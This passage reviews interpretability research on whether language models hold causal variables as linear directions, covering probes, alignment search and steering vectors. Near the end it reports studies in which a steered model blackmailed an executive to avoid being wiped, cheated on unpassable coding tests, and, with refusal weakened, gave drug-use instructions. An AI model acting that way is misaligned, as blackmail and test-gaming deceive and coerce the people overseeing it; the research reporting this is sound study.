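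The second row prevents the model from succeeding only by linking "so" with "able". Without examples in the prompt, LLaMA had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80. In LLaMA, swapping activations between "so" and "yet" in early to middle layers could flip the answer. At the last token, swapping a layer's whole output started to flip the answer around layer 15. Information about the relation therefore affects the answer, and its effect reaches the last token by the middle of the network.

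However, their probes tested for the answer word, the sentiment of the verb and the sentiment of the first clause, but not for whether the sentence was causal or contrasting. "Able" is the right answer in one causal sentence and one contrasting sentence, so even a perfect probe for "able" would not show whether a sentence is causal.

### Causal Tongue-Tie

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct attempt to read causal relations from a language model. It uses CLadder, a dataset of questions that follow short stories with made-up probabilities. The main test has 80 yes-or-no questions about stories that contradict common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer.

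For each question, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt and the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". They also wrote a partner question with cause and effect swapped. They trained a linear probe on stories that agree with common sense, then applied it without retraining to stories that don't.

In seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and one Mistral model, the probe's accuracy was at least 0.969, while the accuracy of the models' own answers was between 0.35 and 0.525. Results were similar for DeepSeek-7B (0.975 for the probe and 0.475 for the answers) and for a version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning (0.994 and 0.487). Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the causal direction that the story supports, but that their answers default to common sense.

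The claim about common sense is doubtful. A model that always relied on common sense would score near zero on questions chosen to contradict it, not near one half. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.537 even on stories that agree with common sense. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek answered yes to all 80 questions, which gave them 0.475 because 38 of the correct answers are yes. These models seem to have answered at random or defaulted to one answer.

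### Controls on the probe

Picking the best layer for each model might inflate the probe's accuracy, so the researchers also tested layers 8 and 16 in every model, and accuracy stayed at 0.919 or above. They also applied each model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to activations from earlier layers. This gave accuracies of only 0.500 to 0.583, so the probe had found information that the model's output step could not yet decode into an answer.

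A shuffled-label control tests whether a probe is flexible enough to score well even on arbitrary labels. Ding and Zhang gave each combination of cause and effect, such as smoking and cancer, a random label and trained a new probe to predict it. These probes averaged 0.64 to 0.69, well below the probes trained on the real labels. They scored above 0.5 partly because 13 of the 31 combinations appeared in both the training and test questions, so a probe could memorise their labels.

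In this control, a question and its reversed partner always had the same random label. The result therefore makes it unlikely that the real probe merely memorised topics, but it can't show whether the probe relied on the question's word order.

### The arrow or the answer

That order matters because the two questions in a pair share one story, and so one arrow. Only the question changes, from "Does smoking cause cancer?" to "Does cancer cause smoking?" A probe that separates the two questions can't be reading the arrow alone. The full set of possibilities is:

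| | Does A cause B? | Does B cause A? |
|---|---|---|
| Story in which A causes B | Yes | No |
| Story in which B causes A | No | Yes |

A probe for the arrow must separate the rows of this table, a probe for the question's wording separates the columns, and a probe for the correct answer separates the two diagonals. Each pair lies within a single row, so the arrow stays the same while the wording and the answer change together.

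Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the format of the question. Two details strengthen this concern. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained and tested on the commonsense stories already reached 0.988 accuracy at layer 4, which is early for a causal judgment. The probe's scores also appear to count both questions in each pair, since 0.994 is 159 out of 160, while the models' own answers were scored on 80 questions. If so, the reported gap between probe and model accuracy compares different sets of questions.

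The main evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the causal arrows do differ between stories. Some stories describe a direct cause, some a common cause, and some only a correlation. In others, causal wording contradicts the evidence. Two further groups have identical observed frequencies and differ only in what the story reports about an intervention. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe was right on all 144 questions, 24 from each of the six groups.

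The model's own answers were also right every time, so there was no gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's to explain. The correct answer was "Yes" exactly when the story had a direct arrow, so this experiment can't distinguish detecting the arrow from detecting the answer either. The probe read the model's last layer, where by construction the choice between "Yes" and "No" depends on a linear function of the activation. It could have succeeded just by reading the answer the model was about to give.

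Other results suggest that the probes depended heavily on wording:

- When the researchers left both groups with matched frequencies out of the training data, the probe got only 2 of 24 direct-cause questions right, although the model still answered all of them correctly.
- Across five phrasings of the same questions, probes scored at least 0.95 on the phrasing they were trained on but averaged 0.672 on the others.
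- With an earlier set of templates, the probe accepted all 20 common-cause stories as direct causes.

The best evidence for something more abstract is that a probe trained on CLadder scored 0.844 and 0.913 on two parts of CounterBench, which uses invented words. Those scores come from layer 24, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. At layer 16, the scores were 0.506 and 0.606.

Probing at the end of the story, before the question begins, would remove much of the ambiguity. In the transformers tested here, the activation at one token can't depend on later tokens, so the probe couldn't pick up the question's wording or the answer's polarity. If the two kinds of story also used the same words equally often, a successful probe would be much better evidence that the causal arrow can be read from the activations.

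### Erasing, pushing and replacing

Ding and Zhang intervened on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B to test whether the model uses what they had found. They used the direction along which the activations for paired questions differ most, which may not be the direction the probe uses.

| Intervention | Effect | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the direction (30 pairs) | Difference between paired outputs falls by 96% | Random direction: no fall. Direction from nonsense stories: 32%. All linear information about the label: 22% |
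| Push along the direction (80 questions) | Accuracy changes by at most 0.025 | Random direction: no change |
| Replace the whole activation (42 wrong answers) | 24 answers corrected (57%) | Random donor: 13. Average difference: 8. The question's own activation: 0 |

The 96% is less impressive than it looks because removing the direction in which two activations differ most makes them more alike. In the last layer, only the output step remains, so the outputs become more alike too. A random direction is a weak control because it contains almost none of the difference in a space of thousands of dimensions. The most revealing control is LEACE, which erases all the information a linear probe could use to predict the label. It removed only 22% of the difference, which suggests that most of the difference between the paired outputs came from something other than that information.

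The push was a poor test of whether the direction controls the answer, because it moved every activation to the same position along the direction, whether the correct answer was yes or no. If the direction perfectly controlled "Yes", the push would have turned all 80 answers into yes and produced an accuracy of 0.475. The number of yes answers is a better measure than accuracy, and the strongest push raised it only from 54 to 57. Ding and Zhang say that with 80 questions they can't detect changes of less than about ten percentage points.

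The result of replacing the whole activation has a simpler explanation than a hidden causal direction. Each replacement activation came from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly. Nothing after the last layer depends on the original prompt, so the patched model must give the commonsense question's answer. The 57% may mean only that this answer also happened to be right for the original prompt in 24 of 42 cases. Swapping a learned subspace in an earlier layer would be more informative.

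A test without a probe gives stronger evidence that the models can use the direction of causation. On the stories that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 when asked whether one thing caused the other, but 0.988 when it had to choose between A → B and B → A. The correct arrow was always the first option. A preference for first options doesn't fully explain the score, since the same model was right less than 40% of the time when the first option was "Yes, A causes B". It could therefore get the direction of causation from the story and use it to answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the model stored that direction linearly.

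### How few studies look for the arrow

Few studies are comparable to *Causal Tongue-Tie*. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, point out that evaluations of causal reasoning often rely on the accuracy of the final answer, which can't show what happened inside the model. The largest model that Ding and Zhang probed is from 2024, and results like theirs may not carry over to today's best models, which are far more capable.

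Several studies examine something close to a causal relation. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) replaced the names in CLadder questions with placeholders, so that "husband" and "alarm" became X₂ and X₃. Language models often answered the two versions differently, even though the causal model and the correct answer were the same. Patching the activation at the answer position could transfer the answer from one version to the other. But the models can't have computed their answers only from a representation of the causal graph and its probabilities, because then the names wouldn't have mattered.

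*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) describes an attempt to recover a causal graph from the final activations of language models reading stories. The variables are the background, the condition and the ending, and the expected graph has an arrow from each part to every later part. Since every pair is connected, only the order of the variables is left to discover, and stories usually present them in that same order. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) also describes probes for arrows, but those arrows link the steps of an argument, not causes in the world.

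The evidence is better for a direction that represents a whole structure. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a model read sequences whose transitions followed either a grid or a ring. Adding the direction from "ring" to "grid" moved its predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid pattern, while random directions and directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect. However, the grid and the ring specify only which items can follow which, not causal relations between variables.

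*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) gives a philosophical reason to expect language models to learn causal structure. Scientists find causes by changing one circumstance at a time and checking whether the result changes. Pietsch argues that training does something similar with text, because a huge corpus contains many passages that differ in only a few words, and the model learns which of those words affect what follows. If the corpus is well chosen, the structure the model learns should match causal relations in the world.

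The argument depends heavily on that condition. If Cheryl's diary never mentions her potassium level, the word "banana" changes the probability of "migraine", even though bananas don't cause her migraines. The argument also gives no reason for the result to be linear.

### Readable but unused

Even if a probe could read the causal arrow, the model might not use it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested pretrained models on sequences from hidden Markov models, like those in the work of Shai and colleagues. A linear probe could read the correct beliefs about the hidden state from OLMo-2-1B with a high R², but even replacing the entire residual stream at the tested site had no effect on the model's predictions. Across settings, models predicted better where such interventions had a larger effect.

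Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters through training. After 1,000 steps, linear probes could detect the variable that determined the right answer with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. The largest model's answers started near chance, at 0.524, and passed 0.9 only at the end of training. Pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. A model can do very little after 1,000 steps, so the probes may have picked up a surface feature of the prompts, as they may have in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. Xun's earlier work on a small transformer found a similar gap between locating information and steering with it.

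Such a gap is easier to explain in a task with a known solution. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets. After "([{", the next closing bracket has to be "}". To choose it, the network needs to find the last bracket that is still open, but it doesn't need the number of open brackets, called the depth. A linear probe still explained 71 to 89% of the variation in depth in four versions of the task with up to 40 types of bracket.

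Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from the closing position to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on pairs at least ten positions apart, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. A probe could also partly read the distance between brackets, but removing the eight dimensions most useful to the probe lowered accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random dimensions.

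The researchers found similar behaviour in a small network trained to match verbs to their subjects. Blocking the link from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the network had built part of the same link in the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both.

Another experiment complicates the conclusion that the bracket networks don't use the readable directions. Sharma and colleagues removed eight of these directions from only the query and key vectors, which determine where the second layer attends. Attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.778, from close to 1. The attention step apparently relies on these directions to find the bracket, even though removing them from the residual stream hardly affects the answer. So even if erasing a direction in one place has no effect, the network may still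 use it elsewhere.

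## Searching for subspaces that act as causal variables

Researchers fit a linear probe without testing how the network uses the direction it finds. Another approach uses the network's behaviour to guide the search. Researchers propose a simple causal model of how the network might do a task and match each variable in the model to some part of the network. They then check whether changing that part has the effect the model predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general theory that describes activation patching, concept erasure and steering in the same terms. In this theory, the simple model is an abstraction of the network if interventions on matching parts of the two have matching effects.

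### Carrying the one

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, illustrate the method with two-digit addition. Their simple model has a carry variable, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. For 17 + 25, it computes:

- carry = 1, because 7 + 5 = 12
- ones digit = 2
- tens digit = 1 + 2 + carry = 4

The carry in 30 + 47 is 0. If we put that carry into the first sum and change nothing else, the simple model outputs 32 instead of 42.

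To test whether part of a network's activation holds the carry, we run the network on 17 + 25, which has a carry, and 30 + 47, which doesn't. We then replace that part of the activation for 17 + 25 with the same part from 30 + 47 and let the network finish. An answer of 32, which is 17 + 25 without the carry, supports the hypothesis. An answer of 42 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 77 would suggest that it brought over the whole second sum.

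Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. A single 32 could be an accident, so they test many pairs of sums and score the match by its swap accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the simple model's answer.

### Learning which part to swap

Swapping individual neurons can miss a variable that several neurons hold jointly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1:

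h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

For the inputs (0, 1), the output is "false". Replacing the first input with its value from (1, 1) should make it "true". But if we replace the first neuron's activation, h₁, with its value from (1, 1), the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the output stays "false", because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees separates the inputs. Replacing the first rotated coordinate with its value from (1, 1) then makes the output "true".

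Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation from examples:

1. Researchers choose a variable in the simple model, a place in the network, and a number of dimensions k.
2. They pick a base input and a source input. The simple model gives the answer y* that the base should have once the variable takes its value from the source.
3. They run the network on both inputs and swap only the part of the activation that lies in a k-dimensional subspace:

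   h′ = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base)

   The columns of Q are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.
4. They adjust Q by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, to minimise the following sum over many pairs:

   −Σ log P(y* | base input, with h′ in place of h_base)

5. They measure the swap accuracy, ideally on pairs that the search has not seen.

When k = 1, the subspace is a single direction. Steering adds the same vector to the activation for every text, whereas a swap changes the activation's component along that direction to match the source input's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns the size of the subspace.

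Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with a swap accuracy of 1.00 on the training pairs, compared with 0.73 for the best alignment with groups of individual neurons. A further search inside the subspace for the first pair found no separate representation of the first object, so the network seems to store whether the objects match rather than which objects they are.

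The same check gave a different result in BERT, an older language model, which the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. One subspace seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, again with an accuracy of 1.00. But it split almost perfectly into one part for each word, so it represented the two words rather than the relation between them. A subspace that seems to represent "smoking causes cancer" could likewise represent only "smoking" and "cancer", and researchers would need the same follow-up search to find out.

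### Results in language models

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared DAS with simpler methods on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method supplied one direction, and the researchers measured how far swapping the two sentences' activations along that direction shifted the log-odds towards the other verb. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the average shift across tasks was 9.95 for DAS, 3.42 for a linear probe, 2.91 for the difference between average activations, and 0.01 for a random direction.

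DAS has an advantage here because it is the only one of these methods that trains on the model's outputs, but this training might also create an effect where the model has none. As a control, Arora and colleagues repeated the tests with "dog" and "give" as the target words. After they subtracted the effects on this meaningless task, DAS scored 2.48, the probe 3.79 and the difference in averages 2.85. DAS also found effects in an untrained model.

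Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses a wider range of tasks, with fixed pairs of inputs so that researchers can compare methods fairly. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition based on it. One team entered the part about causal variables, with two nonlinear extensions of DAS. One applies a squashing function, tanh, to the learned features, and the other adds a small neural network. The table gives swap accuracies in Llama-3.1 8B as percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

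| Variable | Whole activation | Selected neurons | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in addition | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not entered |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) | not entered | 81 (94) |
| A city's continent | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| A city's country | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
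| A city's language | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |

DAS performed best overall among the original methods. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The nonlinear extensions added 8 to 12 points for facts about cities and 4 points for the position of the answer, but nothing for the carry. Arad and colleagues note that the small network operates only during training. So its gains may come partly from a better search rather than from a nonlinear code in the model. They also ask for more controls, because a flexible method can learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

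The most instructive failure was the search for a carry variable in addition. Llama-3.1 answered 96% of the addition questions correctly, yet Mueller and colleagues found only weak evidence of a carry variable in it. In Gemma-2, which tokenizes numbers one digit at a time, the results were no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the models may have no such variable or may represent it nonlinearly. In either case, correct answers are poor evidence that a model follows the procedure a person would use.

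### When the map does the work

A more flexible map from activations to variables could capture a nonlinear carry, but it can also make the test meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

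Addition shows how this can happen. Since 17 + 25 has its own activation, a flexible map can label it "carry 1", as a lookup table would. After the swap, the map has to turn "carry 0, otherwise like 17 + 25" back into an activation. That activation could be any that makes the network answer 32, such as one close to the activation for 15 + 17. The network then gives the required answer, but the map has done the arithmetic. The map could do the same for any other method of adding, including methods the network doesn't use.

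The theorem applies to networks that solve the task, but experiments found the same problem in networks that can't. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", which should continue with "Ann". The simple model's one variable is whether the giver is named first or second. With a flexible map, swap accuracy reached 100% even in Pythia models with random weights. With a linear map, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model roughly followed the model's own performance during training and came close to 100% only at the end.

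Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the model uses, but if they allow any map, they will find variables that it doesn't use. A successful linear swap is informative about whether models store causal variables as directions, mainly because the restriction to linear maps gives the swap a real chance of failing, as it did for the carry. But the search assumes linearity, so it can't show that the model has no better nonlinear representation of the same variable. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see the linear map's progress during training as support for linear representations, but they say they can't justify this formally.

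Restricting the map to be linear doesn't fully prevent false matches either. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, swap accuracy with a linear map was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could partly control an untrained network if its layers were far wider than its input. Even a genuine match may not be the only one, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can fit the same network.

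Testing on new data is a fairly easy check. When the training and test sentences contained different names, Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed on the test sentences, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. If a subspace really holds the model's variable for smoking, a swap should also work on patients, phrasings and diseases that were not used in the search.

### Swaps that open an unused pathway

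Sutter and colleagues also mention a 2023 criticism that applies to linear subspaces. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which they called an interpretability illusion.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, and later layers read only b. In ordinary notes, a is 1 for smokers and −1 for non-smokers, while b is always 0, so the model doesn't use smoking information from this activation. A swap along the diagonal (1, 1) replaces the non-smoker's component in that direction with the smoker's. The two activations differ by (2, 0), whose component along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the non-smoker's activation moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This changes the output because b is now 1. Swapping a or b alone would not change the output. DAS could easily select the diagonal, because its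 training favors any direction along which a swap produces the required output.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including several of the researchers who developed DAS, replied in 2024. They argued that good explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the reported cases resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The example illustrates the first point if it is changed so that a and b are both 1 for smokers and −1 for non-smokers. The diagonal is then the natural direction for smoking, even though half of its squared length lies along a coordinate that nothing reads. An unread component therefore doesn't prove that a direction is an illusion. Swapping b alone distinguishes this case from the original example, because it changes the output only if b normally carries the information.

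### What it takes to call a direction a causal variable

Joshi and colleagues propose a standard that matches each kind of claim to the evidence it requires. Applied to a model that reads hospital notes, it looks like this:

| Finding | What it supports | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts whether the patient smokes | We can decode smoking from this layer | The model uses it to make a diagnosis |
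| Swapping a subspace changes the diagnosis | Changing this subspace affects the diagnosis in notes like those tested | The model needs this subspace, or no other would do |
| Adding a vector changes the diagnosis, and more of it changes it further | The vector gives some control over the diagnosis | The vector is the model's own variable for smoking |

A vector that can control a model's behavior may mix several concepts or rely on a shortcut, and many other vectors may work equally well. Before calling such a vector a variable, Joshi and colleagues want evidence that it works across different kinds of text and that its effect is specific to a small subspace. Ideally, changes to it should also combine with the rest of the model's computation as a causal model predicts.

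They treat whether a subspace is necessary as a counterfactual question, namely whether removing it would have changed the output for a particular input. This is easier to answer for a network than for a patient, since we can run the network on the same note with and without the subspace. The difficulty is deciding what to put in the subspace's place and what to hold fixed. Other parts of the network may also provide the same information. In one of Sharma and colleagues' small networks, for example, accuracy collapsed only when they blocked two links at once.

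Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. The stronger reading often comes from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use only out of convention.

Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, take the more pragmatic view that a method should be judged by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, a steering vector that works may not need to be a causal variable. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to the real goal only if the task rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail later. They point to model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

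### Steps in a computation and causes in the world

A direction could meet this standard and still correspond to nothing in the world the text describes. Millière and Buckner describe the simple models as hypotheses about the algorithms that a network implements. The carry in an addition problem and the position of the right answer in a list, for example, cause nothing outside the task. Swaps can reveal causes in the world only if the proposed model describes those causes.

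For the questions about cities, the correct answer after a swap depends on the proposed causal model. Mueller and colleagues treat a city's country, continent and language as separate variables, with no arrows between them. If a swap changes the country of Paris to Japan, the network should still answer that Paris is in Europe. A model in which the country determines the continent would require "Asia". The benchmark therefore rewards swaps that change one attribute and leave the others alone, where a different simple model would reward swaps that also change the attributes that depend on it.

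None of the benchmark's simple models includes an event in the world that causes another. *Causal Tongue-Tie* asked about such causes, but it swapped whole activations at the last layer. A better test could use the hospital where 15% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have cancer. Researchers would learn a subspace for smoking from questions about smoking alone, replace its value for a non-smoker's note with its value for a smoker's, and then ask about cancer. If the notes contain no other evidence about cancer, the predicted risk should rise from 1% to 15%. If the search also trained on the cancer question, it could succeed by finding any direction that raises the predicted risk.

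Swapping the effect instead of the cause would show whether swaps work like evidence or like interventions. Suppose researchers swap "has cancer" into a note that mentions neither smoking nor cancer. The predicted probability that the patient smokes should rise from 20% to 79% if the swap works like evidence, and stay at 20% if it works like an intervention.

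## Steering large models along a direction

Swapping part of an activation requires a second input with the right value of the variable. Steering doesn't, which makes it practical for large models. Steering is also a stricter test of linearity, because the same added vector has to work whatever else the text contains.

### Building the vector

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces steering back to image generators of the mid-2010s, where researchers changed features such as facial expressions by moving along a direction in the model's internal space. In 2017, researchers changed the sentiment of a language model's text by fixing the value of a single unit. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which uses whole vectors. It takes the difference between the model's activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate",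 and adds it to the activations during later runs.

A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one, so researchers now usually take the difference between averages over many texts, called the difference of means. Averaging tends to cancel unrelated differences between the texts, but not systematic ones. For example, if a hospital's notes about smokers are mostly about men, the vector for smoking will also point towards men.

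The weights of a linear probe are a second source of steering vectors, but a probe that predicts a concept well can still steer it poorly, as with gender and language in the four-word vocabulary. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (s + a, a), where s measures smoking and a measures age, and the two are independent. The best probe for smoking is (1, −1), because it subtracts age from the first coordinate. But increasing smoking by one unit at a fixed age moves the activation by (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) instead raises s by two units and makes the patient one unit younger. The difference of means gives the right direction here, because smokers and non-smokers have the same average age.

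Sparse autoencoders, which learn their features without labels, provide a third source of directions. Each feature has one vector for detecting it and another for adding it back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, explain that the detection vector, like the probe (1, −1), may also respond to things other than the feature, so researchers steer with the other vector. They still need to find out which concept each feature represents, often by asking another language model to label it.

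### Layer and strength

Steering with a vector also requires choosing a layer and a strength. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In both models, the difference-of-means vector steered about twice as well at the earlier layer. With every method, increasing the strength made the response less relevant to the user's instruction. At the earlier layers, increasing the strength made the concept clearer in the response at first, but then the concept faded.

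The best steering strength also depends on the concept, so Wu and colleagues generated responses at 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one using half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half. This compares methods fairly, but a causal model should also predict the effects of the other strengths. If steering worked only at a strength chosen by trial and error, it would be weak evidence that position along the vector measures anything.

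### Hundreds of concepts

Steering works for a wide range of concepts. In "Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models", published in *Science* in February 2026, Daniel Beaglehole and his co-authors steered open models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek, towards 512 concepts in five classes, such as fears, moods and locations. Finding the vectors for a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. These details come from UC San Diego's account of the study, *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

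An earlier version of the work, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, explains the method. At each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor f to recognise the concept from the activation. They then compute the matrix

M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ

where ∇f(h) is the direction in which a small change to the activation h raises the prediction fastest. They retrain the predictor with M as its measure of distance and repeat the two steps. The main eigenvector of the final matrix is the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive, and they add it, multiplied by a fixed strength, at every layer and token position.

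The detector is therefore nonlinear, but steering adds a fixed vector at each layer. Beaglehole and colleagues also steered toward two concepts at once by adding their vectors, for example to make a model give dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. Both effects appeared together, but the example doesn't show that either vector alone would leave the other concept unchanged.

Some effects go beyond word choice. When the researchers weakened refusal, a model gave instructions for using cocaine. When they strengthened a conspiracy-theory mindset, UC San Diego reports, a model described a satellite image of the Earth as part of a NASA plot to hide that the Earth is flat. A conspiracy theorist might well say this, so the effect resembles propagation from a mindset to a particular belief. However, the method steers every layer, including the last ones, where the vectors can directly make certain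 words more likely. It therefore can't show whether the model inferred the claim from the new mindset or the vectors favoured words such as "NASA" and "hoax".

### Emotions that change decisions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a stronger case of a represented state affecting behaviour. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the researchers had the model write short stories in which a character felt it, 12 on each of 100 topics. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral text. They took most of their vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

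The emotion vectors responded to the situation a text described as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. The activations along these vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect choices. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as "be trusted with something important to someone" and "format data into tables and spreadsheets". From these choices, they calculated an Elo score for each activity, as in chess. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector more (r = 0.71) and the "hostile" vector less (r = −0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual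 Elo scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

Across the 35 emotions tested this way, the correlation between a vector's activation and the model's preferences predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85). This makes it unlikely that steering merely disrupted the model, since disruption would not raise some scores and lower others in the predicted pattern. But the added vectors were large, at half the typical length of an activation.

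Pushes only 5% of that length changed decisions in a longer task. The model played an email assistant that learned that an executive might be about to wipe it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 72% of runs when steered towards "desperate" and in none when steered away from "desperate". Steering towards "calm" also reduced the rate to zero, while steering away from "calm" raised it to 66%.

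In a second task, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. Changing the steering strength along the "desperate" direction from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. In one steered run, the model cheated even though its text showed no obvious signs of desperation, so its own emotional language probably didn't cause the cheating. In the blackmail task, the text did become frantic, and those words could have influenced the model's later decisions.

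The effects also depended on the particular emotion, not just on whether it was pleasant. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate. With "angry", the rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then fell. In one run at 0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten Johnson with. Rage is a believable explanation, but Sofroniew and colleagues arrived at it after reading the runs, whereas a causal model would have had to predict the peak in advance.

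Steering towards "calm" also had the side effect of making the model more willing to go along with users' unlikely claims, while steering away from it made responses harsher. Sofroniew and colleagues thus have evidence that the emotion vectors influence several kinds of decision, but little reason to expect that steering with one of them would change only one behaviour.

### Steering compared with prompting

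These successes don't show whether steering works better than asking the model in a prompt. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering with prompting and with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. It has 500 concepts, each with 144 training examples. Another language model gives each response three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero.

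The table gives average scores across the four layers. It also shows how well each method recognised a concept in new text, measured by AUROC:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Recognition (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA, another light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one learned direction | 0.543 | 0.938 |
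| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Linear probes detected concepts about as well as the difference of means did, but steered less than half as well. This result fits the example of smoking and age.

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a direction both to recognise a concept and to make responses containing it more likely. At the earlier layer of the smaller model, it scored 0.633, close to prompting at 0.698. Adding a fixed vector can therefore work much better than the difference-of-means results suggest, if researchers find a better vector. But training on the outputs doesn't guarantee a better vector. Another method, which learned a vector only by making the desired responses more likely, had the lowest average of all, 0.026.

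Later work has improved on several of these scores. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that choosing autoencoder features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features with user-assigned tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The features they selected steered almost as well as LoRA, although prompting was still better. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products.

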